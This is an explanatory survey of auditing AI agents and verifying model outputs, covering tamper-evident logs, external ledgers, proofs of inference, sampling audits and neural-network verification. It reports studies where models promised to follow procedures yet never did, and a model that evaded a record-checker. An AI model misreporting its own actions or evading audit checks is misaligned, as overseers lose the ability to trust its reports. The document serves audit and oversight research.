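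An auditor needs a record of an agent's actions as well as the agent's own account of them, because the account can be wrong. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models from 2024 and 2025 to follow a set procedure, such as opening each file individually, and compared their answers with a log of their tool calls, which Shin treats as an independent record of what they did. Under default conditions, none of the models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction all ten times but never followed it. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. The rates might differ for newer models.

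Later evidence casts doubt on that assumption. The log is written by the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. They also ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent accepts only one call at a time, and when the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

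Ordinary faults can have the same effect. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records are lost when several processes write to one log at the same time. The log silently lost 9.66 per cent of its records with two processes and 31.32 per cent with eight.

### What tamper-evident logs prove

A hash chain protects entries after the software has written them. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and *H* a hash function, the log stores with each entry the value

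*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, altering an entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate these hashes, so the chain also needs a safeguard such as a secret key or an outside party who keeps a copy of the latest hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain with a secret key on logs of ten entries. The check detected all 500 attempts at tampering, which covered five kinds of attack, including changing a field, deleting an entry from the middle and swapping two entries. The test did not include cutting entries off the end of the log. This leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so the missing entries go undetected unless someone outside knows how long the log should be.

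These checks cannot reveal an event that the harness never recorded, or recorded falsely. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, yet the chain verified in all 28. The four-level integrity scale does not distinguish accurate records from false or incomplete ones. Even Level 3 shows only that the key holder signed the entries, and in many systems the key holder is the company under audit.

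Zhao and colleagues prove that cryptography cannot show that a log is complete as long as the audited party writes all the evidence. Their proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent sent three emails, all with approval. In the other, it also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of its log. The log, including its hashes and signatures, is identical in both histories, so any procedure that reads only the log must give the same answer for both. If asked whether every email had approval, it would be wrong about the second history if it answered "yes" and wrong about the first if it answered "no", so it can only answer "undecidable".

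Incomplete records can be enough to disprove a firm's claim that every email was approved, but not to prove it. A single email without approval refutes the claim, even if half the other records are missing, provided that the list of approvals is complete.

### A second writer

Coverage can be measured when something other than the harness also keeps a record. In Zhao and colleagues' hypothetical case, a mail gateway that logs every outgoing email records four messages with attachments from the agent's account. The agent's signed log has three of them, so its coverage of the messages seen at the gateway is three out of four. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so its status is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

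Dai and colleagues tested this approach on programming agents. Their ledger sits outside the harness, at two points the harness cannot avoid. It stores every message between the harness and the model, and it logs every process the harness starts and every file it changes. A program then compares the ledger with the record. Anything missing from the record is an omission, and anything the record adds to the ledger is a fabrication or a rewrite.

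In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules of comparison before the runs, then made one alteration in each of 66 records. The program found 64 of the alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions, and its search for fabrications flagged none of 84 unaltered records. People and language models given only the records did much worse. On another set of 115 altered records, the model that was best at telling altered copies from genuine ones detected 49 per cent of the changes and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority, detected 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent.

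The ledger method has limitations. On an earlier set of records, the program wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine ones. After the researchers added exemptions, it flagged only one. A model that knew the rules fooled the original program in all 35 attempts in which it repeated a genuine sentence from the record, though a stricter version caught this trick. The runs lasted at most seven minutes. The method also assumes an honest operator, since a company that runs both the harness and the ledger could falsify both. To rely less on this assumption, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the strictest test. The copies matched the ledger exactly.

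A different approach is to design the software so that no action can happen without a log entry. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that, in its framework, each decision on a proposed action adds exactly one log entry, which no later step changes. The proof covers only actions inside the framework, so an auditor would still need evidence that the agent cannot act outside it, for example through a second network connection.

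### Whether accountability needs auditability

The claim that an agent system must be auditable to be accountable rests on three premises. One is that accountability requires a finding on compliance and the name of whoever is responsible. This premise is true under Nian and colleagues' definition of accountability, but not under Bovens's, which also allows a forum to punish a company for keeping no records.

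They also assume that every defensible finding needs all five dimensions. That is true of the complete verdict *V*, but an investigation may need only part of it. If company policy forbids sending account numbers outside the firm and the email contains one, an auditor can prove the violation from the text alone, without knowing how many drafts came before it. A court might also hold the company liable without finding out which component failed. The missing dimensions matter more for deciding which employee was at fault or how to prevent another leak.

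The premise most open to challenge is that the evidence must come from the system's own record. Nian and colleagues say that an auditor must be able to reach the findings from the record alone. But in the email case, the recipient has a copy of the message, the mail gateway has logged its delivery, and the model provider may have stored the exchange that produced it. If "the record" means only the agent's log, a company can be held to account even when that record is inadequate. If it includes everything that anyone has kept, the claim holds, but it means little more than that a defensible verdict requires enough evidence to defend it.

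The threshold rule makes the strict version of the claim even harder to defend. Under this rule, a company that requires coverage of 0.95 and achieves 0.90 does not have an auditable system, even if it recorded the disputed email perfectly. The claim is more convincing as practical advice, because a company that relies on evidence held by others cannot control whether a customer keeps an email or a provider deletes its logs after a month.

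### Record formats and the Auditability Card

Designers of audit trails differ on what a record should contain. Experts from companies, universities and government institutes who met in Singapore in 2026 endorsed the broad principle that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. They want developers to log how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Nian and colleagues ask only for actions and their context, which are easier to count and to compare with outside records. A model's account of its own reasoning may also be unreliable, as a model's promises were in Shin's experiment.

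*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes adding a hash-chained entry each time information or control passes from one component to another. Each entry records the time, the acting component, the person or organisation responsible, the approval in force and how many times the agent has already used that approval. It also lists the checks the software ran and whether each was a fixed rule or a model's judgement. With these fields, an auditor could determine whether the agent complied with the approval policy in the email case, and whether it had used one approval for fifty messages. At an illustrative 512 bytes per entry, a thousand entries would take up about half a megabyte.

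Other designs focus on protecting entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains with copies of hashes on a blockchain, and encrypts the contents so that a company can disclose one event without revealing the rest. It explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so it protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event is recorded.

For public reporting, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short form that developers would publish with an agent system. It asks:

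- which actions the system records;
- which phases of a run the record covers;
- which policies a machine can check;
- how much of the chain of responsibility is available;
- what protects the record from modification;
- what happens when logs are missing.

The sample card for Aegis lists an incomplete chain of responsibility and no built-in way to recover missing logs. The card has no scores and developers fill it in themselves, so it helps buyers ask better questions but does not show whether the answers are true. Zhao and colleagues would add the name of whoever writes each record, so a buyer could see when a vendor's "tamper-proof" log has no second source.

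### Logging duties and standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Whether an agent is covered depends on what it does. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them, so a company could comply and still be unable to tell who approved an email.

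Technical standards could fill in some of this. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has a draft on identity and permissions for AI agents that requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao and colleagues point out that the draft's seven minimum fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. Under the proposition about missing fields, a log with only those seven would not be enough to determine whether the agent had emailed someone outside the company.

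Two further drafts deal with logging in AI systems generally. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers common capabilities and requirements and a model of the information to log. The European one, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went out for comment in May. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act, so a company that follows the European standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Neither was final by late September 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the project entry for the European edition of the international standard, lists a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first logging duties apply.

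## Checking which model produced an output

A log can record which model wrote an email, but that record is only as reliable as whoever wrote the log. A company that advertises a large model could serve a smaller one at busy times and log the larger one's name. Customers would be unlikely to notice, since both models write fluent text. Honest mistakes can have the same effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool use was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to that of a reference version. The paper also mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded the company's answers for weeks before anyone found it.

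### The exact claim

The claim to check is that a particular output came from a committed model on a particular input. If *c* is the company's published commitment to its weights *w*, *x* the input and *y* the output, the claim is that

*y* = *G*(*w*, *x*, *s*)

where *G* is the procedure that generates text and *s* stands for its settings. These include the numerical precision, the temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is) and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices.

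A vague definition of any of these lets the company cheat. If *s* omits the precision, the company can round the model's weights to four bits each, which makes it cheaper to run and usually a little worse. If *x* covers only the customer's message, the company can change the hidden instructions it places before the message. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save money, such as skipping layers, dropping the earlier part of a conversation or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

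Even a precise claim concerns only the weights behind *c*, because a commitment binds particular weights, not the name a model is sold under (Lim and Yong, 2026, *Seal, Then Sample*). Someone other than the company has to confirm that *c* belongs to the model the company advertises.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Proof systems work with whole numbers from a finite set called a field, so the company first converts the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. It then writes the computation as a long list of equations, most of which describe matrix multiplications. For other functions, the company proves that each pair of input and output values appears in a public table.

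The checker can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. In a method that Freivalds published in 1977, a checker who wants to know whether *Y* = *WX* picks a random vector *u* and tests whether

*uY* = (*uW*)*X*

This test only multiplies matrices by vectors, which takes much less computation than multiplying two matrices. If *Y* is wrong, the test passes with a probability of at most one divided by the number of elements in the field, or about one in 18 quintillion for a field of 2⁶⁴ elements. In Freivalds' version, the checker needs *W*. Modern proof systems apply a similar random test to polynomials that encode the matrices, and use commitments to keep the weights hidden.

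The checker therefore needs only the commitment, the input, the output and the proof. The checker must still trust the cryptographic assumptions, the translation of the model into equations and, for some systems, whoever generated the public parameters. Lim and Yong generated their parameters locally for testing, and warn that whoever does so may know a secret that makes false proofs possible.

The main obstacle has been the time it takes to generate a proof. According to figures quoted by Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 986 seconds to generate commitments for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, a single run through all the model's layers. They also repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days.

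That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, and is probably much too high. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. At this rate, 803 seconds is enough to prove a pass over about 2,048 tokens. Since a model can process a finished text in one pass, one proof of that length could in principle cover the whole reply.

Newer systems are faster. *Sable* reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on a model with 32 billion parameters, while zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long. Part of the gain comes from a newer graphics processor (GPU) with 3.5 times as many cores, and *Sable* does not hide the weights. FlashProve, which predates Song's similarly named system, does hide them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter. At about 0.6 picoseconds, a proof for 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters would take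 roughly 20 seconds. Song notes that, per GPU, FlashProve still takes 71 to 93 times as long as a commercial-grade system takes to read the same text.

Proving times are hard to interpret without knowing the model, the hardware and the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 model on 32 processor threads, and 526 seconds for a larger GPT-2. Increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the time by about 1.8. *NanoZK* (2026) reports about 5 seconds, but for only one component of a model with layers 64 or 128 numbers wide. Modern language models have layers thousands of numbers wide. *NanoZK*'s GPU figures are projections.

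Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The 183-kilobyte proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

A chip's attestation shows which program a machine loaded. To support a claim about which model produced an output, that program must also compare the model's weights with *c* and sign the input and output together. Otherwise, a customer learns that the machine loaded the right program, but not that the program produced this reply.

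The checker needs only the manufacturer's public key and the hash of the expected program, not the weights. But the checker has to trust the manufacturer, including the chip's internal software and its resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. Nobody can calculate a soundness error for this method because no formula gives the probability that someone has extracted a key.

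Attestation adds far less overhead than a proof. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 showing that the protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 per cent with one. However, the protocol depends on particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. At least one proposed scale of audit grades requires hardware attestation for its highest grade.

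### Re-execution and activation fingerprints

A checker who has the weights can run the model again and compare the outputs. Requiring an exact match would cause many false alarms, because computers round after each addition, and the order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times with random word choice switched off.

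Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far a reply departs from what the checker's own copy would have written. A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓ*ᵢ. A common sampling procedure adds random noise *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ

If the provider and the checker share a seed, they add the same noise. The checker finds the token with the highest *z* and subtracts the *z* of the token the provider claims to have drawn. The difference is zero when the two tokens match, as they do over 98 per cent of the time. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set using honest runs.

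Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC) of detection rate against false-alarm rate, considering only false-alarm rates up to 1 per cent. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation. Token-DiFR detected four-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Coarser rounding of the model's cache, its working memory of the text so far, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

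An activation fingerprint needs fewer tokens because the provider also sends a compressed copy of some of the model's internal values. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records the 128 largest values in the final hidden layer and packs them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Activation-DiFR multiplies the internal values by a random matrix and sends the few resulting numbers. It detected four-bit rounding with two tokens. In the hardest comparison, where the provider and the checker used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect coarser cache rounding with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token.

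Fingerprints do not show how the provider chose the words. A dishonest provider could write a reply by hand, run the advertised model over it and send genuine fingerprints. Token-DiFR would detect this, because the seed leaves almost no choice of tokens.

Both approaches require deciding what counts as the same model. When Karvonen and colleagues ran one of the Qwen models in a different software package, with the same weights and settings, its output differed from the reference about as much as it did with coarser cache rounding. They left that package out of their main honest baseline. Including it would have widened the tolerance and hidden more real faults.

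The checker must have the weights and the full prompt, and Token-DiFR also requires the seed. Customers of a company that keeps its weights secret cannot use these methods, but the company or an auditor with white-box access can. Customers of open models can make spot checks with the temperature set to zero, which removes the need for a seed. However, a provider that recognised these requests could use the proper model for them and a different one for other requests.

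### Proofs over a random sample

Proving only part of a computation takes less work but increases the soundness error. Lim and Yong divide a run of the model into chunks, roughly two per layer. The provider commits to the values that pass between chunks before a random draw determines which chunks it must prove. It also always proves the chunks that connect to the prompt and the answer, so it cannot reuse a proof for a different conversation.

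The researchers ran this once on Llama-2-70B, using a server with 2 terabytes of memory and no GPU. The provider's side committed to all 163 chunks and proved five in 1,259 seconds. Checking took 46.3 seconds. Running the integer version of the model took another 13.5 hours. Both researchers work for TrueOpen, which funded the research and plans to use the protocol commercially.

The soundness error in that run was very large. Two of the five proved chunks were the compulsory ones, so the random draw covered three of the other 161. If *b* of *M* chunks are false and the draw takes *s*, the chance of missing all the false ones is

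*q* = C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With one false chunk, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. A provider that repeated the same fault would face even odds of detection only after 37 independent audits.

The provider must also be unable to predict or influence which chunks are drawn. In a simpler version, the commitments determine the draw. A dishonest provider can then vary a false value until the draw misses it, and each attempt takes only 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Lim and Yong therefore call for an outside random number, supplied only after a trusted service has recorded one set of commitments.

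Some methods check selected internal values instead of proving each chunk. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and checks a sample in 12.44 milliseconds. Its security depends on cryptographic assumptions and on the assumption that the internal values of different models are separable, which it supports with experiments. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) have the checker choose the layers that matter most to the output. On LLaMA2, this added 0.97 per cent to the provider's time, and checking took 0.12 per cent of the inference time. Both methods have a statistical soundness error that depends on which values the checker selects.

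Song's FlashProve-Next combines sampling with zero knowledge and works on the model as the company actually runs it, without converting it to integers for serving. The proof shows that each sampled step lies within the rounding error that the hardware could produce. Let *σ* be the share of the computation that is wrong, weighted by cost, *Q* the number of attempts a cheat can make and *ε* the acceptable chance that any of them succeeds. The number of samples needed is then

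*k* = ln(*Q*/*ε*) / −ln(1 − *σ*), rounded up

With *Q* = 2⁶⁴ and *ε* = 2⁻⁴¹, this gives 105 samples when *σ* is one half and 691 when it is one tenth. The protocol draws that many from each of three pools, so the totals are 315 and 2,073.

The threshold *σ* defaults to one half, so a provider could do slightly less than half of the computation wrongly in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating affects much more than half. In tests on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, four-bit rounding corrupted 68 per cent of the computation, or all of it when counting steps that depended on a faulty one. A provider who knew the threshold could still mix correct and incorrect computation to stay below it.

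Proving a complete reply from that small model with 153 samples took 450 seconds, and checking the proof took 10.8 seconds. Including preparation, the provider spent about 103 times as long on the proof as on the reply. Song's full-reply proof for a model with 4 billion parameters used only six samples, and the proof in the test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered one component rather than a reply. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

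### The methods compared

The table gives each method's published results in the setting where it was tested. Times in seconds are comparable only between rows with similar models and hardware.

| Method and date | Model and hardware | Soundness error or detection | Honest runs rejected | Provider's cost | Checker's cost | Weights hidden from checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-13B, one A100 GPU | Negligible error for the integer model | None by design | 803 s per pass | 2.36 s (7B model) | Yes |
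| Trusted hardware | H100 GPU | No calculable error | No figure | 2.9–15.4% of throughput | Checking a signature | Yes |
| TOPLOC, 2025, as tested by Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 and H200 GPUs | AUC 0.999 for cache rounding | Up to 1% | 32 bytes per token | One pass of the model | No |
| Activation-DiFR, November 2025 | Same | AUC 0.999 for cache rounding | Up to 1% | 7.25 bytes per token | One pass of the model | No |
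| Token-DiFR, November 2025 | Models of 8B to 30B, A100 and H200 GPUs | AUC above 0.999 for four-bit rounding, 300 tokens | Up to 1% | None | One pass of the model | No |
| Baser and colleagues, 2026 | LLaMA2 | Error depends on the layers selected | None by design | 0.97% of inference time | 0.12% of inference time | No |
| Lim and Yong, September 2026 | Llama-2-70B, server without GPU | 98.1% error for one false chunk | None in one run | 1,259 s, plus 13.5 h to run the model | 46.3 s | Not guaranteed |
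| Song, November 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B, RTX 6000D GPU | Error of at most 2⁻²⁰ if half the work is wrong | None in 1.85 million steps (other models) | 450 s | 10.8 s | Intended, but security proof incomplete |

The soundness errors and the AUC scores are not comparable. The AUC scores cover only the faults that Karvonen and colleagues introduced, such as coarser rounding or a wrong seed. They also tested one deliberate evasion, adjusting the temperature so that the text looks statistically normal. This defeated a simpler test but not Token-DiFR.

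Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million steps of matrix arithmetic in honest runs. If the steps were independent, this would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1.6 in a million per step. Song's target is about one failure in a million per reply, and each reply involves many sampled steps, so the test alone cannot confirm it. The argument for the target also depends on the hardware keeping its rounding errors within published limits. With a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used software library, 2,268 of 3,024 test rows fell outside those limits in two kinds of matrix multiplication on the small Qwen model. An honest company using that setting would be unable to prove its replies.

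### How many replies to check

Checking every reply is too expensive for most of these methods, so an auditor would check a random selection. If a share *f* of replies come from the wrong model and each check is perfect, the chance that *n* checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the company substitutes 1 per cent of replies, 300 checks catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. If it substitutes 0.1 per cent, reaching the same probability takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed depends on the share of substituted replies and is the same whether the company serves a million replies or a billion.

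False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 300 checks of an honest company is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26 per cent. An auditor who accused a company after a single alarm would wrongly accuse about one honest company in four.

Requiring two alarms before accusing a company would cut the chance of wrongly accusing an honest one to about 4 per cent, but the chance that 300 checks include at least two substituted replies is only 80 per cent. The 4 per cent figure assumes that false alarms are independent, but an unusual GPU might cause a whole series of them. An auditor could also follow up each alarm with a slower and more exact test.

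An auditor who checks only some replies, and only some chunks of each, can miss a fault at either stage. Suppose the company substitutes 1 per cent of replies and each substitution leaves one false chunk. If a check like the one on Llama-2-70B catches that chunk with probability 3/161, the auditor would need about 16,000 checks for 95 per cent confidence of catching a substitution. At 1,259 seconds each, the proofs would take 234 days on that server. A real substitution would probably falsify many chunks and be easier to catch.

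Checks must also be independent. Lim and Yong can prove twelve short replies together in 181.9 seconds, while proving them separately takes about 1,188 seconds. But the twelve replies proved together share one random draw, so they do not count as twelve independent checks.

### What a proof leaves to assumption

Many proofs concern an integer version of the model, which may not behave like the original. Lim and Yong compared the two versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The integer version's most likely next token matched the original's at about 85 per cent of 334,705 positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. Small differences add up as a model writes, and when both versions continued 16 short prompts by eight tokens, only five of the continuations were identical. Lim and Yong did not measure agreement for the 70-billion-parameter model.

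An earlier integer version of TinyLlama rounded some values so coarsely that it wrote nonsense. A proof for that version would have been just as valid. Lim and Yong conclude that a developer should publish evidence of how closely the integer version follows the original, separately from any proof.

A company that wants to keep serving the original model could run the integer version afterwards and prove that run. The proof would show what the integer version does with the prompt, but it would not be evidence that the original produced the customer's reply.

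Song avoids the integer version by accepting small rounding errors, but this tolerance gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat. The risk is greatest with long documents, because a model gives most earlier words very little weight when choosing the next one, so a provider could skip many of them and stay within the tolerance. For a text of 32,768 tokens, Song estimates that a provider with perfect knowledge of these weights could save 52 to 55 per cent of the computation. An additional measurement reduces this to 33 to 37 per cent. Lim and Yong also cite Zamir, who constructed networks in which deviations small enough to pass at every layer together steer the final output.

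The proof may also begin later than the customer expects. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves the scores of reward models, which rate other models' replies. The proof starts from the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so it does not cover the conversion from text to numbers. Lim and Yong also note that a valid proof does not necessarily show how much computation the provider did.

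### Published evaluation results

The same methods could support an audit of a published test score. Suppose a company reports that its model answered 870 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly. Proving the score requires more than 1,000 proofs that the committed model wrote the answers. The company must also show that:

- the questions were the complete benchmark, with none removed or replaced;
- the stated scoring rule gave each mark;
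- the marks add up to the published total;
- the committed model is the one that customers use.

Liao and colleagues show why a proof of the computation alone is not enough. A generic proof for a reward model stayed valid after they made six kinds of substitution in the information around it, such as the request or model version it belonged to. Their own system ties each score to a particular request, set of weights and numerical configuration, and it rejected every substitution they tried.

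A reward model's score is similar to an automated grader's mark in a benchmark, so the proving times for reward models suggest how long a provable evaluation would take. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to produce and 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check. At that rate, proving the marks for 1,000 answers would take about 14 to 57 hours on one machine of the same kind, not counting any proof that the tested model wrote the answers. The provable version also ranked pairs of replies the same way as the original in only 93.5 to 99 per cent of cases, and the disagreements could matter when two models have similar scores.

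Sampling works well here because a company has to falsify many answers to change a score much. To raise its result by five percentage points on 1,000 questions, it must change at least 50 marks. An auditor who picks 59 questions at random, after the company has committed to all its answers and marks, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified mark.

With trusted hardware, a protected program could load the committed weights and the benchmark, run the test and sign the result. This would take less computation, and the questions could stay secret from the company if the program received them encrypted. The auditor would have to trust the chip and inspect the testing program.

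Neither approach stops a company from running the test twenty times and publishing the best result, unless the company has to register each attempt in advance. A proven score also doesn't rule out that the model saw the questions in training, or show that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Proving how a model behaves on inputs outside the test is a separate problem.

### Proof of training

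A proof of training would show where the weights came from, for example that a developer trained the model on a declared dataset and left out forbidden material. A commitment can't show this because it only identifies the model.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured how long it takes to prove one challenge of 512 tokens. The time rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, so a model 104 times as large took only 8.3 times as long. These timings cover only the forward computation. A training run on a trillion tokens contains almost two billion 512-token stretches, and proving them one after another at 130.6 seconds each would take about 8,000 years. The method remains experimental, and at these speeds a developer could prove only a small sample of a large training run.

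## Proving how a neural network behaves

The medical chatbot that recommends a double dose would pass any proof of correct inference, because such a proof covers only which model ran. Formal verification of a neural network is a proof about behaviour. It shows that for every input in a stated set, the network's output stays in a stated set. If *f* is the network, *D* the set of inputs and *S* the set of acceptable outputs, the claim is that

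*f*(*x*) ∈ *S* for every *x* in *D*

*D* usually contains too many inputs to test one by one. In the most common case, called robustness, *D* contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and *S* contains every output that gives the photograph its correct label.

### A worked example

Suppose a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and computes

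*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. Only one of the two terms can be positive at a time, so *y* is the distance between the two numbers and never exceeds 1.

The simplest verification method tracks the smallest and largest value that each part of the network can take. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Adding the upper limits gives *y* ≤ 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the method ignores the fact that the two terms cannot both be large. It leads to different verdicts on three claims:

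- "*y* is at most 2.5" is proved, since *y* cannot exceed 2.
- "*y* is at most 0.8" is refuted by a counterexample, since *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 give *y* = 1.
- "*y* is at most 1.5" is unknown. The claim is true, so no counterexample exists, but the bound of 2 is too loose to prove it.

Better methods can prove the third claim. One is to replace each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2, so

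*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

Another method, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. In the opposite case, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. Two cases are enough here, but a network with *n* ReLUs that could each be active or inactive may need up to 2ⁿ cases.

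*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. The simple interval method is sound but incomplete. A program that always answered "unknown" would also be sound, so a useful benchmark has to reward correct, definite answers as well as penalize false ones.

### The rules of VNN-COMP

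Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. All 13 read networks in the ONNX file format and properties in the VNN-LIB format. A version of VNN-LIB released in 2026 can also express properties that involve several networks.

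The competing teams, universities and companies such as Collins Aerospace propose the problems, and the teams vote on which sets count towards the main track. The team behind the winning tool proposed or helped propose 7 of the 24 sets in 2026. In some of these, it had removed the problems that a simpler version of its method could solve. This keeps the test difficult but means the competition's success rates do not apply to ordinary networks.

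The organisers run every tool on cloud machines that cost the same. Each problem has its own time limit, such as 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier or 100 seconds for an image classifier. The time limits in a set can total at most six hours under the rules.

A correct proof or a correct refutation earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs 150. If a tool's answer is right with probability *p*, giving it pays off on average only when

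10*p* − 150(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must exceed 93.75 per cent. The deterrent has a limit, however, because a tool's score for a set of problems cannot fall below zero. On the sentence classifiers, a tool called NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones. It finished with −3,270 points, which counted the same as not entering.

For most problems, the organisers do not know the right answer in advance. A tool that claims a refutation must supply a counterexample. The organisers run this input through the network to see whether it breaks the property, and anyone else can do the same. A tool that claims a proof does not have to supply anything, so others must trust the tool unless a rival finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for the competition.

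### Results and network sizes

α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, won the competition in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. It gave one wrong answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, settled 3,108 and had no wrong answers on record.

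The winner of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 in 2026 and 1,566.9 out of 1,600 in 2025 (for 2025, see Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). These totals do not measure progress, because the problems change and the best tool on each set receives 100 points regardless of how many problems it settles. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN received 100 points for refuting 36 of 45 claims and proving none.

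Progress is easier to measure on problems that have stayed the same for years, such as those in ACAS Xu. This benchmark consists of 45 small networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. When researchers first tried to verify the networks' properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

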